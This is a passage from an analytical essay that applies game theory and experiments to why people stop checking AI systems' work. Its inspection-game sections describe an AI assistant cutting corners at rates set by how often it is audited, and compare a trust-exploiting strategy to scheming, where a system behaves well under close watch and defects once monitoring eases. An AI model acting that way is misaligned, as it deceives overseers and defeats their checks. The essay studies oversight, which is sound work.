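Koriyama and Ozkes similarly change the cognitive hierarchy model so that a level-k player counts her own level among the possible opponents. If players average 1.5 steps of reasoning, a level-1 player then expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% to be at level 1. She guesses 22.2, instead of 33.3 as in the original model. A level-2 player in the level-k model also guesses 22.2, so this guess could come from a second step of reasoning or from a higher opinion of one's peers.

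A model can make absurd predictions if it assumes that players ignore others who reason at their own level. Koriyama and Ozkes consider a jury that decides by majority vote. Each juror sees a noisy signal centred on −1 or +1 and votes one way if it is above a cutoff she chooses. With 19 jurors, the equilibrium cutoff is about −0.07. If level-0 jurors use a biased cutoff of −5, a level-1 juror sets hers at 101 to cancel out the bias of the other 18. A level-2 juror in the level-k model then overcorrects to −1,913. If jurors allow for others at their own level, the level-2 cutoff is −0.06.

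Koriyama and Ozkes also ran a voting experiment with 140 people and asked them afterwards about the other participants. Of the 140, 96% said that others reasoned as they did at least sometimes. This suggests that few people think they reason more deeply than everyone else, although participants weren't paid for accurate answers. However, neither of these models includes opponents who reason more deeply than the player.

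### What moves reveal

When players take turns, each move is evidence of how deeply the player who made it is thinking. In *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, Schipper and Zhou (2024) propose that a player assigns her opponent the highest level below her own that fits the moves so far. They contrast this with a model by Lin and Palfrey, in which a player starts with a belief spread over several possible levels for her opponent and revises it as the game goes on.

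Suppose a level-3 player starts with the cognitive hierarchy shares, again with an average of 1.5 steps. She expects her opponent to be at level 0 with probability 28%, level 1 with 41% and level 2 with 31%. He then makes a move that a level-2 player would always make, a level-1 player would never make, and a level-0 player, who chooses at random, would make half the time. In Lin and Palfrey's model, she thinks there is a 69% chance that he is at level 2 and a 31% chance of level 0. Under Schipper and Zhou's rule, she concludes that he is at level 2.

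Suppose he makes a move that only a level-4 player would choose on purpose. She has ruled out level 4 from the start, and levels 1 and 2 don't fit the move. If level-0 players might do anything, both approaches lead her to decide that he is at level 0, because a move too deep for her to understand looks random to her.

This reverses the previous section's problem, in which a mistake could look like skill. If overseers reasoned this way, strange code would make them think less of the assistant, and they would presumably check more. Kasparov reacted differently to Deep Blue's bishop move, which he took as a sign of a grandmaster's help. People evidently can imagine a mind that sees further than they do, or at least further than they expected, but these models cannot represent a person who imagines one.

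### Facing someone beyond one's own depth

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, described the problem in 1928, in a passage that Schipper and Zhou quote. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing to Dover by train with Moriarty in pursuit, and each tries to work out whether the other will get off at a station on the way. Morgenstern remarks that the intellectually weaker man might have surrendered at Victoria Station, which would have made the flight unnecessary.

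A player who thinks her opponent reasons more deeply than she can is unable to work out what he will do. She could reason to her own limit and act on the result, as in Alaoui and Penta's model. She could play the equilibrium, if she knows it, assuming that a very deep reasoner will have found it. Or she could make a safe choice. In the game with numbers from 11 to 20, the equilibrium choice is 11 and the safe choice is 20.

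Copying the equilibrium is risky. A player who names 11 receives 21 tokens if her opponent also names 11, earns the bonus if he names 12, and otherwise receives only 11 tokens. Naming 20 guarantees her at least 20. Ignoring the small chance that he names 12, she should name 11 only if she is more than 90% sure that he will too.

Few of Alaoui and Penta's students named 11, which would have earned the least in nearly every version of the game. The best choices were 17 and 18. Few students jumped to or from 20, though cautious players might have. Most of the changes involving 11 or 20 were of two or three steps. This favours the idea that people play at their own limit, but Alaoui and Penta looked for these jumps when the bonus changed, not when a student met a stronger opponent.

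In Barak and Costa-Gomes's beauty contest, by contrast, a few students chose the equilibrium, apparently because they expected the language models to find it.

An overseer has similar options, although the comparison is an inference. The programmer can check the parts of the code she understands, insist on a textbook method, or replace the code with her own simpler version. She can also defer to the AI system, whereas a player in these games cannot defer because the opponent never offers a move to adopt. Alaoui and Penta's model could at most predict where the programmer will stop analyzing the code. It gives no reason to expect her to accept the rest when she could reject it.

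Her limits alone can explain her deference only if people accept work they cannot evaluate. That is plausible when the tests pass and rewriting the code would take an afternoon. But if she accepts the code because she supposes that the assistant understood what she could not, her belief about its depth is part of the reason. The first two explanations are harder to separate than they look, because her limits can explain why she is unable to judge the code, while her opinion of the assistant determines what she does about it.

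### The Colonel Blotto tournaments

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that people pay little attention to whether their opponents are machines. The researchers ran three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing forces among battlefields. In their version, two candidates each distribute up to 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match.

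Each entry was a single list of nine numbers and played once against every other entry. The first tournament had 205 valid entries, all from people. The second had 207 from people and one from each of several language models. The third had 207 from people and 207 from models. People could submit a different entry for each tournament.

The obvious starting point is to split the trips evenly, with 11 for each of the nine states and one left over. A player can beat this by giving up one state and spreading its trips over the other eight. A player who expects that can give up a second state, and so on. Dagaev and colleagues counted each abandoned state as one level, so an entry with five strong states is at level 4. About half of the human entries in every tournament were at level 4.

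Level-4 entries also did best, earning 34 to 44 more points than level-0 entries after adjusting for the players' backgrounds. No other level had a reliable advantage across the tournaments. A player who gives up a fifth state has only four strong ones left, too few to win a match without gains elsewhere. Dagaev and colleagues caution that they inferred the levels from the entries, and that different reasoning can produce the same numbers.

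People took the top ten places in each tournament. In the third, they won an average of 4.63 states per match, against 4.37 for the models. Since each match awards one point in total, the published scores imply that human entries averaged about 238 points in that tournament and model entries about 175. Many of the models were small, but the strongest models of autumn 2025 beat the average person, though they lost to the best people. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268.

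Dagaev and colleagues found that people hardly changed their strategies when models joined. Level-4 entries made up 54.6% of human entries in the first tournament, 50.2% in the second and 48.3% in the third. Four of the top ten entries in the third tournament had also been in the top ten of the first. They conclude that people based their choices mainly on the rules and treated the models much like human competitors.

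But these figures describe the group, and its shares can stay steady while individuals change their entries in different directions. The entry form included a question about whether people had changed their strategy for different opponents, but Dagaev and colleagues report neither the answers nor how many people submitted the same numbers each time. The entry that won the third tournament was not in the top ten of either of the others.

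People may also have had little reason to change their entries. The percentages reported for the second tournament imply that it had 23 model entries, so nine out of ten opponents were still human. Models made up half the field in the third, and many of them split their trips almost evenly. But an entry with five strong states beats an even split by five states to four, so someone who correctly expected the models to be shallow could have kept her level-4 entry and won those matches. A player who kept the same numbers may therefore have ignored the models, expected them to play like people, or expected them to play badly.

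This behaviour is harder to reconcile with a widespread belief that the models reason very deeply, since people who believed that would have had a reason to look for something better. The change of opponents was also hard to miss, because each tournament had its own page on the form, which described the field and asked for nine new numbers. This somewhat supports Dagaev and colleagues' interpretation.

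But the design made it easy to put little effort into the later entries. People filled in all three entries on one form with one deadline, and saw no results in between. Ties went to whoever had submitted earlier, which slightly favoured finishing quickly. The prizes were signed popular science books for the top ten in each tournament and the top ten overall, plus lunch with one of the researchers for the overall winner. Someone who had spent an hour on her first nine numbers could copy them into the other two entries in a minute, and had little to gain from spending another hour on the models.

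## The case that checking stops because it costs more than it returns

Like the people who entered the Blotto tournaments, an overseer may have little to gain from further effort. Even if she knows exactly how often a system errs and can find its errors, she may have good reason to accept its output unread, because checking takes time she could spend on something else.

### A rule for checking

Let e be the chance that an output contains an error, d the chance that a check would find it, L the loss the error would cause, and c the cost of the check. If the overseer accepts the output unchecked, she expects to lose eL. If she checks, she pays c and still suffers the loss when she misses an error, so she expects to lose c + e(1 − d)L. Checking is the better choice when

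e × d × L > c

Suppose a defect in the payment service would cost $1,000, and a check takes $20 of the programmer's time and finds half of all defects. Checking is worthwhile when the assistant's error rate, e, is above 20 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 4%. If she knows that e is 3%, she is right to skip the check, because it would save $15 on average and cost $20. Every defect then gets through, at an average loss of $30 per change, even though she believes nothing false. So an overseer who accepts many errors has not necessarily overestimated the system.

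The rule leaves out false alarms and the work of fixing the errors a check finds. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes the work of fixing errors. In its model, a worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand, which takes effort and may fail, so a check is worth less than the rule suggests. The worker can also do the whole task by hand from the start.

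In the main numerical example, success adds 8 to the worker's payoff and failure subtracts 6. She succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Her average payoff is 4.5 if she works by hand, before subtracting her effort, and 3.1 if she accepts the AI's work. If she is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile, she should hand the task over once her effort outweighs the difference of 1.4. She then goes straight from doing everything herself to accepting everything unchecked, and the success rate drops by ten percentage points. A better AI makes this switch more likely. If the AI succeeded 70% of the time, she would switch once her effort outweighed a difference of 0.7.

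The worker gains from this switch, but her employer may lose, because the employer usually has more at stake in each failure. The L in the checking rule counts only the overseer's own loss. If the assistant errs 8% of the time and the programmer bears only $400 of the $1,000 loss, a check is worth $16 to her and $40 to the company.

### Two beliefs that can stop an overseer

Now suppose that the assistant errs 8% of the time and the programmer bears the full loss. A check saves her $40 on average and costs $20. If she believes the error rate is 3%, she expects a check to save only $15, so she stops checking. She then gives up an average net gain of $20 per change, or $2,000 over 100 changes.

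Another programmer knows that the rate is 8% but thinks the assistant's reasoning is too deep for her to follow. She puts her chance of finding a defect at 0.2, expects $16 back, and stops checking too. If she would actually find half the defects, she also gives up $20 per change. If 0.2 is accurate, she is right to stop, and her own limits explain why she does.

Over-crediting can thus affect both how often an overseer thinks the system errs and how many of its errors she thinks she can find. Small mistakes in both beliefs can together stop her from checking when neither would alone. An overseer who believes that the error rate is 6% and that she finds 50% of defects expects $30 back, and one who believes the figures are 8% and 30% expects $24, so both keep checking. One who believes they are 6% and 30% expects $18 and stops. Telling an overseer the true error rate will not help if she already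 knows it and doubts only her ability to find errors.

An overseer who has stopped checking learns little about whether either belief is right, and a short trial may not teach her much. Suppose she checks 20 changes, with a 50% chance of catching each error. She would find nothing 44% of the time if the assistant errs on 8% of changes, and 74% of the time if it errs on 3%. Finding nothing would therefore only slightly favour the lower rate, and the checks would cost her $400.

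It is also hard to estimate how many errors a person catches. Huang and colleagues illustrate a method for doing so with data on clinicians who read chest X-rays with and without AI. For one clinician and 38 cases, the reported percentages amount to 17 fully correct diagnoses by the clinician alone, 14 by the AI alone, and 15 by the clinician with the AI's output. Their formula estimates that the clinician had a 9.3% chance of detecting an AI error, but this depends on the difference between 14 and 15, a single case. The clinician also spent about a third less time per case with the AI.

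### When the inspected party can cut corners

So far, the system's error rate has been fixed. In an inspection game, the inspected party chooses whether to break the rules based on how often it expects to be inspected. The version in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) has four quantities. The inspected party gains g from a violation and pays a larger penalty, p, if an inspector catches it. The inspector pays k to inspect and earns a larger reward, r, for finding a violation. Each cell below lists the inspected party's payoff first.

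| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the other party complies, which leaves her nothing to find. If she therefore stops inspecting, the other party does better by violating, which gives her a reason to inspect again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random with particular probabilities.

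Let s be the probability of a violation and q the probability of an inspection. Inspecting earns the inspector sr − k on average, and not inspecting earns her 0. She is willing to randomize between the two only if these payoffs are equal, so s = k/r. A violation earns the other party g − qp on average, and complying earns 0. The other party is also willing to randomize only if these are equal, so q = g/p.

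The penalty appears only in the formula for the inspection rate. If the penalty doubles, violations are no longer worth the risk at the old inspection rate, so they become rarer. The inspector then finds too few to justify inspecting as often, and she inspects less until a violation is just worth the risk again. In the new equilibrium, she inspects half as often and violations are as common as before. By the same logic, raising the inspector's reward reduces violations but does not change the inspection rate.

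The inspector's condition is the checking rule with r in place of d × L. With the programmer's figures, an assistant that could choose to cut corners would do so 4% of the time, the rate at which checking breaks even. Suppose the assistant gains 1 by cutting corners and loses 10 if caught, and a check catches cut corners half the time. The programmer would then check 20% of its changes. If the penalty rose to 20, she would check 10%, and the assistant would still cut corners 4% of the time.

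In laboratory experiments, people did not behave quite as predicted. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design for testing the prediction, and Rauhut and Junker report two experiments in Leipzig with 196 subjects. In each period, two people could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay to uncover a theft. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. The penalty was 6 points for half of the session and 25 for the other half, with the low penalty first in the first experiment and the high penalty first in the second. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 periods at each penalty.

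| | Equilibrium | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The heavier penalty reduced inspections, but by much less than the theory predicts. It also reduced thefts, contrary to the theory. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their strategic reasoning is limited. They support this with simulations, which matched the subjects' behaviour most closely when decisions were about half random.

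The simulations are weaker evidence about depth of reasoning than that conclusion suggests. Simulated players with no randomness matched the equilibrium rates on average, although they did not know their opponents' payoffs and only reacted to their own past outcomes. So players can approach this equilibrium without reasoning deeply. Random decisions pull both rates towards 50%, but people may decide somewhat randomly because they are careless or bored, not only because they reason shallowly. Still, the experiments give some reason to doubt that a heavier penalty would have no effect on violations in practice.

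### Whether an AI system's errors are choices

An assistant may mishandle two simultaneous retries because it never considered the case. More checking would catch more of these errors, but the assistant would go on making them at the same rate. A penalty would not deter them, because the assistant did not choose to make them. The simple checking rule is enough for such errors. The inspection game applies when the error rate responds to checking, either because training adjusts the system to the checks or because the system takes likely checks into account as it works.

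Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the game to training. They say that a model has an "incentive" to do something when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. One model, the solver, produces answers, and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge them. At the equilibrium of their game, the solver misbehaves with probability

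(cost of an audit + cost of a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If false alarms cost nothing, this is k/r. As in the original game, heavier penalties for the solver reduce auditing. Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as training proceeds because, they say, models in training will not generally settle at this equilibrium.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on two copies of a small coding model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or abstained, and the other, the auditor, could write a test meant to expose a bug. With adjustable rewards, the share of the solver's responses that were wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver trained with adjustable rewards gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with a simple fixed reward (57% against 84%), but it also abstained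 more and solved fewer problems. Each version of the training was run only once. The experiment suggests that training rewards can change how often a model risks a wrong answer, but it did not isolate the effect of a heavier penalty on auditing.

In another training experiment, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compared frequent audits with small fines and rare audits with large ones, keeping the expected fine the same. Frequent audits deterred better, though the two should have worked equally well if only the expected fine mattered. When 2% of outputs were audited, with the largest fine, the model's win rate with a judge was 0.672, compared with 0.666 with no audits. However, the paper reports that these rare audits halved a second measure, which it calls the capture index.

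Models can also respond to audits without further training. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), five language models had to report which factors influenced a result, under different rules for auditing their reports. The models responded strongly when the prompt made the incentives explicit, and shifted in the same direction, but more weakly, over repeated rounds. The inspection game may therefore describe a system that knows how its overseer checks, even if it is never trained on the results of her checks. It probably doesn't describe the programmer's assistant when the assistant makes an honest mistake in unfamiliar code.

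### Making checks cheaper

If people don't check because it takes too much effort, they should check more when checking becomes easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this in work with AI. Across five studies, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The paper measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that a participant accepted.

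Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so participants could check the suggestion by tracing the route instead of solving the maze. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in the 10-by-10 mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in the 25-by-25 mazes, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help.

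The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), participants accepted more wrong answers than with highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. In an exploratory study, overreliance fell to zero when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw that version.

Highlighting reduces the effort of a check but also makes an error easier to see, so these studies changed c and d together. The fourth study changed only the reward. Its 114 participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. With an AI that is wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth 0.2 cents at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one. Since the AI's accuracy did not change, this is the cleanest evidence in the paper that people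 weigh the returns from checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They did not state the AI's accuracy and gave no feedback during the main task. Beliefs about the AI are therefore less likely to explain the differences, but participants could still have thought better of an AI that showed its route. The mazes also had clear answers and perfectly informative explanations, which someone overseeing code rarely gets.

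Later work also supports an effect of rewards. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that having money at stake made participants more likely to override AI advice and more accurate when they had it. They were still less willing to admit ignorance than people without AI.

The evidence on checks that take less effort is more mixed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a web-browsing agent's record of its work to set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With so few participants,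 the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, making a check faster does not necessarily make it more accurate, and a tidy account of the system's work may raise a reader's opinion of that work.

People also skip easy checks when they think there is nothing to find. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants had fact-checking tools available while they questioned a chatbot, and 87% used one at least once. But some who trusted chatbots highly accepted answers without checking or asked the same chatbot to confirm them. Under the checking rule, people skip a check that takes very little effort only if they expect even less benefit from it, so these participants' belief that there was little to find seems to have mattered.

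### Trust as reduced monitoring

People who deal repeatedly with the same partner can save effort by checking less once the partner has proved reliable. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this reduction in monitoring. It simulates players who meet repeatedly, can cooperate with or exploit each other, and copy strategies that do well. Each time a player checks whether a partner has cooperated, the player's payoff falls slightly.

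A player using the trusting strategy checks every round until cooperative moves outnumber uncooperative ones by a set number. After that, the player checks only occasionally, but permanently returns to checking every round if a check reveals exploitation. With the settings used in most of the simulations, trust begins after three cooperative rounds, and the player then checks a quarter of the time. Over 50 rounds with a reliable partner, the player makes about 15 checks instead of 50. The strategy did well in several kinds of game, and it was the most successful strategy at intermediate monitoring costs in the game with the strongest temptation to exploit others.

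The trusting strategy is vulnerable to a partner who cooperates until trust begins and then stops cooperating. On average, this exploitation lasts about four rounds before a check reveals it if the trusting player checks 25% of the time, and about 21 of the remaining 47 rounds if she checks 4% of the time. Perret and colleagues compare the partner's strategy to scheming, in which an AI system behaves well while people watch it closely and pursues other aims once they watch less closely.

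The trusting strategy also tolerates accidental errors, since a player who does not check cannot retaliate for a partner's mistake. This prevents feuds in the simulations, but an overseer gains no similar benefit from missing a silent defect. The results therefore apply less to honest errors in supervised work than to deliberate exploitation.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI users and developers, where a developer can save money by releasing an unsafe system. In one set of simulations, the penalty for unsafe systems was too small to deter developers by itself. When the cost of monitoring was low, developers came to build safe systems. At a moderate cost, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At a high cost, most users first adopted the systems without checking, developers took advantage, and users then abandoned the technology.

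In this model, a penalty larger than the cost of safety can keep developers acting safely even if users never check, because unsafe developers are penalized either way, unlike in the inspection game. Raising penalties may reduce checking if they depend on what overseers find, but penalties that someone else enforces can still work after overseers stop checking.

The simulations show which behaviour would be worthwhile, not how people actually behave. Perret and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people monitored less when information cost money, and also monitored less in later rounds. They define trust only by behaviour, which makes it easy to measure but doesn't help explain why someone has stopped checking. An overseer who has stopped because she thinks the system is brilliant counts as trusting it, and so does one who knows its faults but is short of time.

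### Telling cost apart from belief

Someone who thinks people stop checking when the effort outweighs the benefit could explain any unchecked output by assuming the check took more effort than it seemed to. In their fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to measure that effort by finding how much pay people would give up for an explanation. In 25-by-25 mazes, participants valued highlighting about 19 credits more than written directions, when a task without an explanation paid 100 credits. Measurements like this limit how much hidden effort a defender of this view can assume.

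Effort alone can't explain some cases in which people stop checking. Kasparov could have spent more time looking for a draw before resigning the second game, with half a point in a world-famous match at stake. The effort of a few more minutes' thought could explain his resignation only if he believed he had almost no chance of finding one.

An experiment could test the cost account by varying the fee for a check while holding overseers' beliefs fixed. Overseers would be told that an assistant errs 8% of the time, and would practise until they knew that they catch half of its errors. If each missed error loses $1,000, a check saves $40 on average, so they should check when the fee is $20 and stop when it is $60. Changing the fee is a better test than making checking easier with explanations, which may also change what people find or how highly they think of the system.

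The reverse test keeps the fee fixed at $20 and corrects overseers' beliefs about the error rate. If they had stopped checking because they thought the rate was 3%, learning that it is 8% should make them start again. If they already knew the rate and had stopped because of the cost, they should still not check. The experimenter would also have to ask overseers how many errors they expect to find, since hearing that a system reasons deeply could lower that estimate too.

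Moving from 3% to 8% changes the best decision only when a check costs between $15 and $40. An overseer should check at both percentages if the fee is $5 and at neither if it is $60, so an experiment that charged either fee might find no effect of belief, even among people who greatly overestimated the system.

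## What changes when people are told the opponent reasons deeply

Overestimating a system's depth of reasoning can only explain why an overseer stops checking if the belief makes her check less. But the Blotto players hardly changed their entries when language models joined, and someone who expects a clever opponent might become more careful. Researchers have tested whether beliefs about an opponent's depth of reasoning affect behavior by changing who the opponents are, or how the opponents are described, while keeping the rules the same.

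### Graduate students and random computers

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (2012), Agranov, Potamites and colleagues ran the beauty contest with p = 2/3 in university classes, with groups of eight and a $10 prize. In one version, 91 students played against each other. In another, 99 students each played against seven economics graduate students who had already made their choices. The students were told in the instructions that these opponents had training in such games. In a third, 85 students each played against seven computers that they knew would pick numbers at random.

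The average guess was 35.1 against fellow students and 28.6 against the graduates. Nobody guessed below 1 against fellow students, but 10% did against the graduates. The evidence for a difference is moderate, with p = 0.078 across all guesses and p = 0.032 among students who took at least one step of reasoning. Each class played only one version, so differences between classes could also have contributed.

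Against random computers, anyone who can take one step of reasoning should guess about 32, whatever they believe about other people. Only 49% of the students guessed between 30 and 37, and Agranov and colleagues conclude that about half could not reason strategically in this game. That may be too harsh, since the exercise took less than ten minutes. In a similar task, 82% of Barak and Costa-Gomes's students responded correctly when they could see the random guesses on the screen.

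In the final group, 54 students each made eight guesses, against sets of seven opponents that ranged from all computers to all graduates. This is the best test of the four because it shows how the same person's guesses change with the opponents. About 43% of the students lowered their guesses as graduates replaced computers, from an average of 34.3 to 16.2. Another 44% raised and lowered their guesses without a pattern, averaging about 45 throughout. Most of the rest never changed their number. Students' beliefs about how deeply their opponents reasoned therefore had a large effect on fewer than half of them and no consistent effect on the others.

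The students who reacted did not expect the graduates to reason especially deeply. If seven opponents' guesses average m, the best guess is 7m/11, so a guess of 16.2 implies an expected graduate average of about 25, which lies between one and two steps of reasoning. Agranov and colleagues give the implied average as 14.8 in one sentence and 24.3 in another, and only the second fits their data. They say the students misjudged the graduates' choices but don't say in which direction, so the experiment can't show whether the students overestimated the graduates' reasoning.

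### Beliefs once everyone understands the game

Some of the students who showed no pattern may have had beliefs about the graduates but been unable to work out what followed from them. Alaoui and Penta's game theory lesson helps to separate beliefs from ability. In it, 80 students learned how the best replies in the game with numbers from 11 to 20 lead down to 11. These students then played against opponents who had not had the lesson, either from their own group or from the other one (science or humanities students, or high or low scorers). Since the students now understood the whole chain of reasoning, any difference in how they played against the two groups should reflect their beliefs about those opponents.

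After the lesson, science students and high scorers named numbers that averaged 1.06 higher against the other group than against their own, while humanities students and low scorers named numbers that averaged 1.14 lower. Both sets of students therefore treated science students and high scorers as reasoning about one step deeper. Before the lesson, changing the opponent had shifted the averages by at most 0.7, so some students seem to have held beliefs that they could not fully act on.

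The lesson had the largest effect on humanities students and low scorers who faced the other group. They lowered their numbers by 1.92, compared with 0.85 when they faced their own group. So a player's own limits matter most when she thinks her opponent reasons deeply, because that is when she would want to reason further than she can. If the same holds for people overseeing AI, which is an inference, correcting a reviewer's opinion of a system may do little until she can follow the system's work.

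There is also weak evidence that people over-credit each other. After the lesson, humanities students and low scorers named lower numbers against science students and high scorers than those students named against each other. Alaoui and Penta infer that the first group thought more highly of the second than the second thought of itself. But the first group also named lower numbers than the second when both faced opponents from the first group, so it may have relied more on the lesson, which ended at 11. Even if the groups' beliefs did differ, the choices don't show which group was right.

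Players also consider how hard their opponents will think. To separate this from the effect of a player's own stakes, Alaoui and Penta had 40 students play for the high bonus against numbers that other people had chosen in the low-bonus game. They report that a significant fraction of students took their opponents' incentives into account. Some of what looks like deeper reasoning at higher stakes therefore comes from players expecting their opponents to reason more deeply.

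### Chess players in the centipede game

Someone who learns that her opponent is a strong chess player might also expect deep reasoning. Two studies of chess players used the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass while the money at stake grows. Suppose the first player can stop and take $4, leaving $1 for the second. If she passes, he can stop and take $8, leaving her $2, and if he passes too, she can take $16. Whoever has the last turn should stop, so the other player should stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first. In equilibrium the first player stops at once, although both players could gain by passing for a while.

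In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped the game immediately, and that every Grandmaster did. In other experiments, people rarely stop so early. When the researchers matched students with chess players in a laboratory, the games came closer to the equilibrium, as one would expect if the students thought their opponents would stop early.

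In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) found almost the opposite. Their world-class chess players behaved like students and virtually never stopped at once. The chess players also played race to 100, in which players take turns adding to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. If each turn can add from 1 to 9, a player who reaches 90 can win whatever the other does, so playing well requires looking ahead but no belief about the opponent. Many of the chess players worked backwards correctly in this game, but their success did not predict how they played the centipede game.

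The payoffs in the centipede game suggest why. In the example, the first player is better off passing once and then stopping than taking the $4 if she thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that her opponent will pass. A Grandmaster who understands the whole argument may therefore still pass because he expects the other player to. The chess players in the two studies may have had different expectations of one another, but we can't tell from their choices alone. The studies' results also differ too much to show how knowing that someone plays chess affects what others believe about them.

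### An auction against a machine trained to play optimally

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, come closer to testing what people do when they hear that a machine is good. They recruited 1,395 people in the UK through the online platform Prolific and formed 1,033 pairs, some of two people and some of a person and an AI agent. Each pair played 30 rounds of an auction for a prize of 100 points. Players raised the standing bid in steps of 5 and could raise again even when already ahead, but only the player who was behind could concede. Both players paid their final bids, and the higher bidder won the prize.

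Under these rules, a player who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 points if she concedes, but only 5 if she bids 105 and wins. Her opponent then has the same reason to continue, and the price can climb far above the value of the prize. In 14.2% of the pairs, the price averaged more than 100 points over the 30 rounds.

Ferraz and Houf separately varied the actual opponent and the description participants read, without deceiving anyone. Some participants read that they faced a human, an AI trained to imitate humans, or an AI trained to play optimally. Others read that the opponent was equally likely to be either of two types, or read only "an AI" or "an opponent". Because each type of opponent appeared under several descriptions, they could estimate the effect of the wording separately from the effect of the opponent's play. When two people who had read only "an opponent" played each other, the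 estimated median price was 56.2 points.

| Change | Effect on the median price, in points | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Description mentions a human | +6.7 | 1.0 to 12.3 |
| Description mentions an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | −15.8 to −1.8 |
| Description mentions an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | p = 0.93 |
| Description mentions only "an AI" | −3.2 | p = 0.28 |
| Opponent is the imitating AI | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
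| Opponent is the optimising AI | −9.3 | −15.6 to −3.0 |

The prize was 100 points, so these figures are also percentages of the prize. The figures for the two descriptions that had an effect differed by about 15% of the prize, whoever the opponent really was. Telling people that the opponent was a machine made no detectable difference unless they were also told that it played well.

In exploratory analyses, people who had read about the optimising machine made about 0.7 fewer raises a round to their own leading bids. When they were behind, they answered their opponent's bids about as often as everyone else. This suggests that the price was lower because they raised less when ahead, with no clear sign that they conceded more.

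Bidding less can also be wise in this auction. If the loser stops one step behind at a price of 56.2, the two players together pay about 107 points for a prize worth 100. At 47.4, which is 8.8 points lower, they pay about 90. However, despite the lower price, pairs in which the description mentioned the optimising machine were 4.6 percentage points less likely to have both players finish with a profit. Holding back also made it harder to beat the AI agents, which never conceded when they were only one step behind. A person could win a round against them only by raising while already ahead.

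The experiment also doesn't show that people overestimated the machine's reasoning, because participants never said how well they thought it played or how many steps ahead they thought it reasoned. Anyone who took "optimally" literally would have overestimated it. Ferraz and Houf had trained the machine on human play, giving more weight to choices that turned out well, and "optimally" described that objective. In the typical match it finished 85 points down, although some large gains raised its average to 171 points up.

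Ferraz and Houf measured only one belief, asking participants after the final round whether they had faced a human or an AI. Overall, 78% guessed AI, including 61.4% of those who had read that their opponent was definitely human. These guesses can't show what people believed while they were bidding, but they raise the possibility that the wording changed how people approached the contest without convincing them of anything about the opponent.

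Ferraz and Houf suggest that people may feel competitive against a human opponent, and may see pushing ahead against an optimal machine as futile. They offer this as a conjecture that fits the results. People might equally have found the contest against a machine less exciting, or expected the machine to avoid a bidding war.

Treatments were also assigned by session, so differences between the people who signed up at different times could have affected the prices. Every session whose description mentioned the optimising machine took place from 19 to 22 March 2026, while the sessions in which people could not face that machine took place in February and at the start of March. The later March sessions also included people who faced the same machine under other descriptions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

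### Computer opponents of known depth

People often think harder when they know how deeply their opponent reasons. *Socially smart software agents entice people* (2017) describes an experiment with the Mod game, which resembles rock-paper-scissors but has many more choices. People played against programs that could reason about what an opponent thinks, including what the opponent thinks about them. Players adjusted their depth of reasoning to the program's, and when they knew that it used two or three such layers, they used up to four themselves and got better results. The experimenters inferred the players' depths from the model that best explained each person's choices, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

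This result doesn't fit Alaoui and Penta's assumption that a player's own depth is the same whoever she faces. It also conflicts with the futility explanation, since people made more effort against a deeper opponent. In the Mod game, that effort improved their results.

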